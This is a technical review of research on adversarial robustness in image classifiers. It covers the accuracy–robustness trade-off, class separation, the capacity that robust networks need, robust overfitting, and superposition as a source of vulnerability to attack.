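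Training can fail when the attacker and the model take turns, each making the best possible response to the other's last move. The attacker shifts the faint feature's mean to −0.03, and the model learns a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the mean to 0.09, and the model learns a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never has the same sign two rounds in a row. If there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, training never converges.

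They tested this on data with one feature that was right 70% of the time and 2,000 faint ones that together predicted the label perfectly. Alternating between updating the attack and updating the weights produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. When they instead put the formula for the worst-case margin into the loss, so that the attack changed along with the weights, the model scored about 70% on both clean and attacked inputs, as a model that relied on the strong feature alone would.

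Ordinary adversarial training avoids much of the problem because it computes a new attack after every small update of the weights. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of updates between attacks in an experiment on zeros and ones from MNIST. With one update, taking turns was about as robust as the direct method. With two updates, it lost about ten points of robust accuracy, and with three, almost twenty. With five, its robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 20%, compared with 80% for the direct method.

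Training on altered inputs does not guarantee that a model will switch to robust features. If each attack is out of date by the time the model has adapted to it, the model can keep learning from non-robust features. It may then keep its clean accuracy but gain no robustness.

The proof covers only linear models, and its definition of a non-robust feature depends only on means. A neural network, unlike a linear model, could use a feature that has the same mean in both classes but a much wider spread in one of them. The definition would count this feature as non-robust, even though a small alteration might not be able to hide the difference in spread.

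### Could a predictor be both accurate and robust?

Tsipras and colleagues designed the artificial dataset so that no predictor can be both highly accurate and robust. This limit is much less certain for photographs. People recognise objects well and hardly notice most adversarial alterations, so human vision seems to have both properties.

Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks. They suggest that the models may do better because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision is also subject to the trade-off.

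Human robustness is also imperfect and hard to measure. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated it at about 90%, but they used images altered to fool a network. People might do worse on images altered to fool a human, though nobody can compute the worst such alteration.

If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can label both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) therefore searched four datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ distance. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

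| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the attacker's budget, apart from three duplicate or very noisy examples left out of the SVHN training set figure and a few similar exceptions in Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value, and an attacker may change each value by at most 8.

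Yang and colleagues then proved that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that makes no errors even when an attacker moves inputs by up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, which works because an attacked image is still within r of its own class and at least r from all the others. The classifier's scores also change gradually with the input, so an attacker has no sudden jumps to exploit.

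They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because its normal distributions extend over all values and so the two classes overlap. The proof of Theorem 2.1 also requires a budget of at least twice the faint signal, while the usual budgets for images are small compared with the distances between classes.

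However, the distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from a finite set of images and the theorem is about all the images that could occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must be rare, because none appear between the test and training sets. They conclude that high accuracy and robustness should be possible on the test images.

The same argument would fail for the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. The faint values of two inputs with different labels differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the largest of 10,000 such differences is almost certain to be above 4. Even among tens of thousands of examples, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, far more than the 0.12 required for a budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, but by Theorem 2.1 no predictor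 for this dataset is both highly accurate and robust. With so many input values, individual examples are nearly always far apart, whether or not the classes overlap.

A good predictor can also exist without training finding it. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only some of those images. They built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets to show that a network can represent such a predictor, but they leave open how to train one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* similarly says that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data.

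Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility in 2018. They argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists, the best current models may still get their accuracy from brittle features. Adversarial training then removes those features, and accuracy falls because the model has not learned anything equally good to replace them. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support part of this reply, since networks that learned from fragile patterns alone still did well on normal test images.

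For photographs, it is more plausible that training fails to find a good predictor than that none exists, but this explanation leaves open whether the lost accuracy can be recovered. In the artificial dataset, the loss is permanent. If a better predictor exists, more data, a larger network or a different method might recover some or all of the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues have constructed a problem that requires more data, and Preetum Nakkiran one that requires a more complex model.

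## Is the robust predictor simpler or more complex?

In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training reduces the number of input values a classifier uses from 10,001 to one. By that count, the robust predictor is far simpler than the standard one. But Mądry and colleagues expected a robust boundary between classes to be more complicated, and they argue that a network needs to be much larger to draw it.

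A predictor can be simple because it uses few features, because it computes a simple function of them, or because a low-capacity model can represent that function. A majority vote over 1,000 yes-or-no inputs uses many features but takes one line to describe, whereas an arbitrary rule over only ten such inputs may need a table with 1,024 entries.

### A problem that rounding solves

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a problem that can be solved both accurately and robustly, but not by the simplest classifiers. The label is +1 or −1. Each of the n input values independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each value by up to ½.

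A linear classifier can add up the values and predict the sign of the total. If n is 40,001, the total averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so the classifier is right 99.997% of the time. Random noise of up to ½ in every value barely lowers its accuracy. But an attacker who moves every value by ½ towards the wrong label shifts the total by about 20,000, which reduces the accuracy to almost zero.

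The attack is easy to undo. A value of +1 can end up anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and a value of −1 anywhere from −1.5 to −0.5. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 recovers the original input exactly, so its robust accuracy is also 99.997%.

In Nakkiran's problem, the conflict between accuracy and robustness exists only for classifiers that cannot round. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, it affects every possible classifier, and rounding would not help because the faint values contain continuous noise.

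Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to k of the values and ignores the rest. Under attack, it is right only if more than three quarters of those k values match the label.

| Values used (k) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 20.0% |
| 25 | 54.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | practically 0% |
| 40,001 | 99.997% | practically 0% |
| 40,001, rounded first | 99.997% | 99.997% |

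Nakkiran turned this pattern into a theorem. For every linear classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1,

$$\text{adversarial error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

where the exponent γ depends on the budget but not on n. Equivalently, robust accuracy is at most the clean error raised to the power γ.

The proof compares how the two quantities change with k. The classifier is certainly wrong when all k values are wrong, so its clean error is at least 0.49ᵏ. To be right under attack, it needs the average of the k values to exceed ε in the direction of the label, although the expected average is only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. By a standard inequality for sums of independent values, the probability of this is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). Combining the two bounds eliminates k and gives

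$$\gamma=\frac{(\varepsilon-0.02)^2}{2\ln(1/0.49)}$$

Nakkiran's formula mistakenly has 0.01 in place of 0.02, which slightly changes the constants. For ε = ½, γ is about 0.16, so a classifier with a clean error of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 48%, and one with a clean error of one in a million can have at most 11%. The real limits, shown in the table, are much tighter.

For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proves only that robust accuracy stays below a fixed level, however many values there are. For this budget, that level is about 89%.

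A learner confined to the equal-weight classifiers therefore has to give up either accuracy or robustness. If it minimises errors under attack, it should keep one value and drop the other 40,000, which lowers its clean accuracy from 99.997% to 51%. The dropped values were still usable, even though this looks just like the switch to a robust but less predictive feature. A learner that could also round the values would have kept all of them and lost neither accuracy nor robustness. The robust linear classifier uses few features because the functions available to it are too simple to use more of them safely.

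### Thresholds in a real network

Mądry and colleagues found something similar to rounding in a network they trained on MNIST. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after standard training. Its accuracy was 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They inspected the weights and found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it only scaled the image, subtracted a constant and set negative results to zero, which amounts to applying a threshold. If the threshold is high enough, a black pixel that the attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 still gives an output of zero. The rest of the network worked from three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

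The first layer had become much simpler when measured by its number of filters, but that number is a poor measure of the information a network uses, because a threshold filter passes on a version of the whole image. The thresholds were also not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build them and the network's other visible peculiarities into a model by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack fooled the model on every test image.

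### A hard problem behind an easy feature

Rounding adds very little complexity, so Nakkiran constructed a second problem in which a robust classifier must be exponentially more complex than a standard one.

The input contains n random bits, z, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that is extremely hard to compute, such as a random function. A random function has no pattern to exploit, so computing it means looking up the answer in a table with 2ⁿ entries, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. But the input also contains the value ε·g(z), which reveals the label. If ε is 0.1, this value is 0 for one label and 0.1 for the other.

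A standard classifier only has to read that value to be right every time. An attacker can remove this information by setting the value to 0.05 in both cases. The bits survive, because a change of 0.1 cannot turn a 0 into a 1. A robust classifier can therefore recover z and compute g(z), which makes it right every time, with or without an attack. But under attack, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time does hardly better than guessing.

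Nakkiran's full version encodes the label in n pairs of numbers rather than in a single value that might stand out. Each number on its own is uniformly random, but the two numbers in a pair are equal for one label and differ by 2ε for the other. Having many pairs makes this signal robust to random noise, but an attacker can still erase it by moving each number in a pair by ε towards the other.

Here all three measures increase together. In the basic version, the standard classifier uses one value and does almost no computation, while the robust classifier uses n values and an exponentially large table. Under attack, a model too small to store the table can do no better than always predicting the same label.

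Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that is merely too hard for networks of a given size. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) similarly describes ordinary networks as fitting the simple features first during training and ignoring robust ones that are more complex.

### Small networks that predict one class

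Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarial training can fail completely on small networks. They started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second, and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled its size. They trained each version both normally and against PGD with a budget of 0.3. Even the small networks learned to recognise the digits with standard training, but with adversarial training they ended up predicting the same digit for every image.

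This is an extreme case of the switch, published a year before Tsipras and colleagues made their argument. A constant prediction uses no features, so no attack can change it. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment and reported the accuracies. After standard training, the smallest network classified 98.25% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked images. After adversarial training, it classified 11.35% of both correctly, the share of test images that show the digit 1. The constant prediction has the lower adversarial loss.

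Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to sacrifice clean accuracy to gain any robustness. Ye and colleagues contradicted this for MNIST. They adversarially trained a larger network while gradually removing filters, until it was as small as the one that had failed. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Relative width | Standard training | Adversarial training from scratch | Cut down from a network of width 8 |
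|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.25% / 0% | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.31% / 92.16% |
| 2 | 98.72% / 0% | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.31% / 93.93% |
| 4 | 99.07% / 0% | 98.15% / 91.38% | 98.87% / 94.27% |

The smallest network could represent a robust and accurate function, but training from scratch did not find it. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with several optimisers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations produced networks that did not give the same prediction for every input, and those networks were much less accurate than the one made by pruning a larger network.

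*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why training gets stuck. It proves that for linear models, above some perturbation budget, the best choice is to set all weights to zero. This fits the earlier calculation for two classes, in which any nonzero weight lowers the worst-case margin once ε exceeds the mean signal of every feature.

Their theorem does not cover deep networks, but these also start training with weights close to zero, and Liu and colleagues found that large budgets make the weights slower to move away from it. Adversarial training also favours dead neurons, which output zero for every input and so never react to an attack. If all the neurons in a layer die, which is most likely in narrow networks with large budgets, the later layers receive no information and the earlier ones stop learning.

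Starting with a small budget and raising it gradually can improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this raised a VGG network's clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% with almost no change in robustness, but a ResNet-18's clean accuracy hardly changed.

A collapsed network shows how strongly the adversarial loss can favour simple, robust predictions, but it doesn't show that no better solution exists for a network of that size. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes a similar collapse, at 11.42% accuracy, to limited capacity. In that experiment, a small network failed after losing 80% of its weights, while the much larger VGG-16 learned the task. That comparison doesn't show whether the small network was too small to represent a solution or too hard to train.

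### Memorising the training images

A large network can also do well on altered training images without becoming robust in general. Researchers call this robust overfitting. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) compares WideResNets of different widths, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The narrowest classified 64.2% of the training images correctly under attack, and the widest 99.6%. On test images, a network trained this way typically gets more than 80% right without an attack but only about 50% under attack.

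To explain this, Li and Li describe a predictor made of two parts. Away from the training images, it behaves like an ordinary, fragile classifier. Within the attacker's budget of a training image, it gives that image's label:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\delta \text{ for some training image } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Li and Li assume that the classes are more than 2δ apart, where δ is the budget, so the regions around images from different classes do not overlap. The predictor makes no mistakes on altered training images and is as accurate as the ordinary classifier on new, clean images, but it remains fragile when new images are altered.

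It needs relatively few extra parameters. For each of the N training images, the network has to check whether the input is less than δ away from that image, which has D coordinates. This takes about N·D parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, N·D is about 154 million, and people have trained networks of that size.

Robustness on new inputs can require a far larger network. Li and Li proved that for some data distributions, it takes a number of parameters exponential in D, even though the classes are well separated and a much smaller network is accurate on clean data. They extended a result from *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022). That paper also showed that if the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough. Photographs probably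 vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they may require a much smaller network than the worst case does.

Li and Li also proved that training can lead to this kind of memorisation, using artificial data. Each input has one patch with a signal that gives the label, and other patches with random noise. The attacker may alter only the signal patch, but can cancel nearly all of the signal. A two-layer network goes through three stages:

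1. It learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs.
2. It almost stops learning the signal, because the attack leaves so little of it.
3. It lowers the remaining loss by memorising the noise in each training example.

A new input has unfamiliar noise, so the network can classify it only while the signal is intact. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network classified all 20 correctly, with or without an attack. On new examples, its accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one.

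The memorising predictor is more complex than the standard one, but it does not use better features. It also keeps its clean accuracy, so such memorisation can explain why robustness does not carry over to test images, but not why real networks lose accuracy on clean images.

### How the cost depends on the budget

The number of parameters needed for memorisation depends on the size of the budget relative to the distance between classes. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) defines ρ as the budget divided by half the distance between the closest two examples with different labels. When ρ is close to 1, the regions around those examples almost touch.

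They proved that robust memorisation takes no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, apart from logarithmic factors, when ρ is below 1/(5N√D). For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that limit is less than one ten-millionth. Larger budgets require more parameters. Some datasets need a first layer with at least ρ² times as many neurons as there are input values, provided there are more examples than values. With 3,072 values, that means at least 277 neurons for ρ = 0.3 and 2,489 for ρ = 0.9.

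Other results show that a smoother function can need more parameters than a jagged one. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, studied networks that fit random inputs with noisy labels. The steepest slope of a network with m neurons that fits n examples must be at least of order √(n/m), apart from a logarithmic factor. This minimum is roughly ten times as high for a network with one neuron per hundred examples as for a network with one neuron per example. A steep function is fragile because a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

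von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a similar result for classifiers. To fit noisy labels while keeping the boundary far from a typical input, a model needs about n·d parameters for n examples with d values each. With only about n parameters, the boundary must run close to the data. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger distances to the boundary and higher test accuracy.

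Both proofs show that a function can be simpler, in the sense of being smoother, and still require a larger network. But they concern models that fit noise in the labels, so they don't establish how many parameters a network needs to learn a clean pattern robustly.

### Fewer classes to tell apart

The difficulty of the task matters too. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) tested this by changing the number of labels while keeping the images the same. They adversarially trained one network to separate a single CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, from everything else. Other networks had to distinguish three or more groups, up to all ten classes.

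A network with more classes has more boundaries for an attacker to cross, which would make the comparison unfair. Qian and colleagues therefore scored every network only on whether it correctly judged if an image showed the chosen class. Confusing two other classes, such as cat and aeroplane, did not count as an error. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

The networks with fewer classes were more robust. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but going down to four or two helped considerably. With standard training, though, networks that had learned more detailed labels had slightly higher clean accuracy on the same question.

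These results fit the idea that robustness uses up capacity. A network that has to draw ten robust boundaries has less capacity for each than a network that draws one. But Qian and colleagues did not vary the network's size in this experiment or examine which features it used. Detailed labels might instead encourage a network to rely on fine distinctions that are easy to attack.

Qian and colleagues then combined ten networks, each trained to recognise one class, into a single classifier. With ResNet-18 networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.5% and robust accuracy from 43.2% to 44.4%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.9%. The combined classifier has about ten times as many parameters as the single network, so the gains may come partly from its size. Qian and colleagues argue that size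 alone has little effect, since a single ResNet-50 was about as robust as a single ResNet-18. They tested robustness using PGD with at most 20 steps, and a stronger attack could erase differences of one or two points.

### How both accounts can be right

The two accounts can describe different predictors. A predictor that is both accurate and robust may have to compute a complicated function of many features. If a network is too small to represent that function, or training fails to find it, the adversarial loss favours a simpler, less accurate fallback that uses only the features that are easy to use robustly. In Nakkiran's first problem, the accurate solution rounds all 40,001 values and the fallback uses a single value.

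If this happens in real networks, wider ones should lose less clean accuracy. The ResNets that Ye and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 broadly show this pattern. Width 16 is the standard ResNet-18.

| Relative width | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Points lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.23% | 57.16% | 27.07 | 34.40% |
| 2 | 87.05% | 71.16% | 15.89 | 42.45% |
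| 4 | 91.93% | 77.35% | 14.58 | 44.99% |
| 8 | 93.11% | 77.26% | 15.85 | 47.28% |
| 16 | 94.80% | 82.71% | 12.09 | 49.31% |

Mądry and colleagues got a similar result when they made a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. The loss of clean accuracy shrank from 13.3 to 7.9 points, while robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Wider networks are also easier to train, which explains part of the improvement. When Ye and colleagues cut the width-2 ResNet down to width 1, its clean accuracy was 64.53%, 7.4 points higher than when the width-1 network was trained from scratch. Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points at this width, much more than in the wider networks, so limited capacity probably matters as well. Even at the largest width in the table, the drop was 12 points. Neither experiment measured which features the networks used.

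The proofs are too narrow to establish this explanation. Nakkiran's trade-off and exponential gap, and Li and Li's account of how training ends in memorisation, hold for distributions designed to produce them. Li and Li's exponential lower bound shows only that some well-separated distribution is that hard. Their upper bound of about N·D extra parameters applies more widely, to any bounded and well-separated data with a reasonably small clean classifier, but it concerns memorisation and not robustness on new inputs. Nobody has proved how complex an accurate and robust classifier of photographs must be. For handwritten digits, Ye and colleagues' pruned networks show that a very small classifier can come close to being both accurate and robust.

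## Do trained networks represent fewer features after adversarial training?

Accuracy figures show that wide networks lose less than narrow ones under adversarial training, but they don't show which features either kind uses. Some researchers have therefore tried to count the features inside trained networks. They define a feature as a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. Counting is difficult because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions.

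### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length one and is present in an input with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. To read off feature j, the network projects the activations onto vⱼ, which gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The second is interference, the false signal from other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. If all the directions are at right angles, there is no interference, but a layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions. Storing more features than the layer has dimensions is called superposition.

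Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present in every input, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

In a pentagon, each feature's direction overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is present with strength 1, its reading is 1, but its neighbours also read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. The network can remove these errors by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if two features are present and an absent one lies between them, the absent feature's reading is 0.62, and subtracting 0.31 still leaves an error of 0.31. Superposition therefore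 works well only if features rarely occur together.

An attacker can make them occur together. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions is at least 0.2, and for simplicity we can take every overlap to be 0.2 or −0.2. An ordinary input might contain three other features with strength 0.5. Each shifts the reading of an absent feature by 0.1, so the total error is at most 0.3. Now suppose an attacker changes each of the 99 other features by only 0.05, choosing the sign so that every change pushes the reading up. The total is

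$$99\times0.05\times0.2\approx1$$

The absent feature now looks fully present. With random signs, the same changes would shift the reading by only about 0.1.

Together, these 99 changes have an ℓ2 length of 0.5. If the attacker instead made a change of that size to the target feature alone, its reading would rise by 0.5. The best attack changes the target and the other 99 features together, which raises the reading by about 1.1. Superposition therefore makes the largest possible shift √5 times as big and the squared error five times as big, where five is the number of features per dimension.

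### The prediction

Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in their toy networks. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They reasoned that a robust network would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features, so it would perform worse. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

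Their explanation for the lost accuracy differs from that of Tsipras and colleagues. In the Tsipras dataset, the faint features are fragile in the input itself, so storing them differently would not help. With superposition, a feature can be robust in the input and become fragile only because its direction overlaps with others. Adversarial training might then remove that feature to make room, but a wider layer could keep it.

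### Toy networks and ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the prediction with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from having every feature in every input to having each feature present 10% of the time. They then trained a second set with a loss that weighted clean and attacked inputs equally, limiting each attack's ℓ2 norm to a tenth of the input's.

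The adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard networks at the same level of sparsity, and they were harder to attack. In one pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network. But the amount of superposition only partly determined vulnerability. Robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, and vulnerability dropped temporarily where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

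Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that represents a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the activations from those features. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each SAE could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. Elimadi's study of GPT-2, a language model, found a change in the same direction.

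Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition. When a layer has more superposition, the SAE has to model more features, more of them are active at once, and their overlaps make them harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any other change in a network that would lower the error.

An SAE's reconstruction error can fall after adversarial training because each input activates fewer features, even if superposition hasn't decreased. Suppose a layer has 64 features at right angles, all active in every input. It has no superposition, but an SAE limited to 8 active features would reconstruct it badly. If adversarial training left only 8 features active per input, the error would fall with no change in superposition. The total number of features could even have risen, provided each input used fewer of them. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before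 training the SAEs, which removes differences in scale but doesn't rule out this alternative explanation.

They also found that the average number of active features in the last stage of the network rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked with PGD. An attack that exploits interference should switch on many features at once, so the result fits their account. But an SAE might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar pattern of activations.

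The paper reports that the network's four stages have between 256 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the sizes for ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has between 64 and 512. The comparison between robust and standard networks would still hold if they all had the same architecture, but it is unclear which architecture was used.

### A classifier that attacks could not fool

Gorton and Lewis's toy networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in 2025). Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network has to compress this information into a narrow layer before it predicts the label.

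This design let Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct label after an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the correct label. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, the network placed the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed at every budget tested. To change the prediction, an attacker had to give another class more evidence, which also made that class the correct answer.

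With more classes than dimensions, attacks succeeded. The table shows robust accuracy for layers with two and five dimensions.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Part of the fall may come from the task getting harder, since the narrower layer goes from two classes to eight. But with the same number of classes per dimension, the wider layer was more robust in every column except the first.

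All the input values in this task are genuine evidence, and the network became vulnerable only because it had to compress them. Superposition can therefore create adversarial examples even when the data contain no misleading patterns.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and the attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. A linear classifier has a best direction of attack whether or not its features overlap. The failed attacks are stronger evidence, because in that experiment removing the superposition also removed the vulnerability.

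In networks trained on photographs, reducing the overlap between class directions improved robustness only slightly. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and trained them on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under an attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The networks may have stayed vulnerable because of superposition in earlier layers or for some other reason. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

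### Exactly seventy features dropped

If adversarial training makes a network store fewer features, it matters which ones it drops. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi tried to find out which, using the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if the weights that encode it had a total length below 0.01.

When all 100 features were the same size, the adversarially trained network dropped more of them than the standard network did. Elimadi then made 30 features large, with values up to 6.0, and 70 small, with values up to 0.2, and labelled the large ones robust and the small ones non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small features. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that abandoning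 non-robust features reduces superposition.

The small features are fragile. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value a small feature can have. An attacker could erase all the small features present in a typical input with about half of that budget. The attacker cannot erase any large feature, because large features are always at least 4.6 when present.

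But the small features are also unimportant. The network's task is to reconstruct its input with the lowest squared error, and a feature's contribution to that error grows with the square of its size. The 70 small features together account for

$$\frac{70\times0.2^2}{30\times6.0^2}\approx0.26\%$$

of the average squared input. A network under pressure to reduce interference would sensibly drop them first even if they were impossible to attack. The standard network shows that small size alone doesn't cause a feature to be dropped without that pressure. To separate the two explanations, one would need fragile features that matter as much to the loss as the robust ones.

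This also makes the experiment a poor model of lost accuracy. Dropping the fragile features substantially reduces clean accuracy in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, but here dropping all 70 barely reduces it.

The exact match at every sparsity level is also less general than it sounds, because the four levels tested, from 78% to 90%, come from the range where adversarial training consistently made a difference. Elimadi excluded data in which each feature was absent up to 70% of the time, because both kinds of network dropped most features, and data in which each was absent at least 98% of the time, because both kept them all. Many features in real networks may be present in less than 2% of inputs, the range where the toy networks dropped nothing.

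Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the retained ones did. The printed formula for interference is WWᵀ, where W is the 20-by-100 weight matrix. This product is a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions, whereas the overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. This may be only a misprint, since the paper averages the values over dropped and retained features, which would not be possible with a 20-by-20 matrix. Even with the right formula, the result would be hard to interpret, because Elimadi rescaled the weights before computing the overlaps, and a dropped feature's weights are so close to zero that their direction may be little more than noise.

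The count of 70 doesn't depend on this formula. It shows that adversarial training can remove a known set of weak, fragile features from a toy network, and it gives one clear example of the proposed chain from fragile features to less superposition.

### When the number of features rises

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction on a wider range of networks and found that it often fails. They trained an SAE on each layer and measured what share pᵢ of the total activation each SAE feature accounted for. From these shares they computed the number of effective features,

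$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure gives little weight to features that the network hardly uses. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks where the true amount was known, SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

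They then trained networks with PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a harder alternative to MNIST with pictures of clothing. They varied the number of classes from two to ten and the width of the networks, and compared each network's feature count with that of a standard network.

| Network or task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rose, to as much as twice the standard count |
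| Ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fell for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell by up to half |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, middle layers | Stayed about the same |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rose to as much as four times the standard count |

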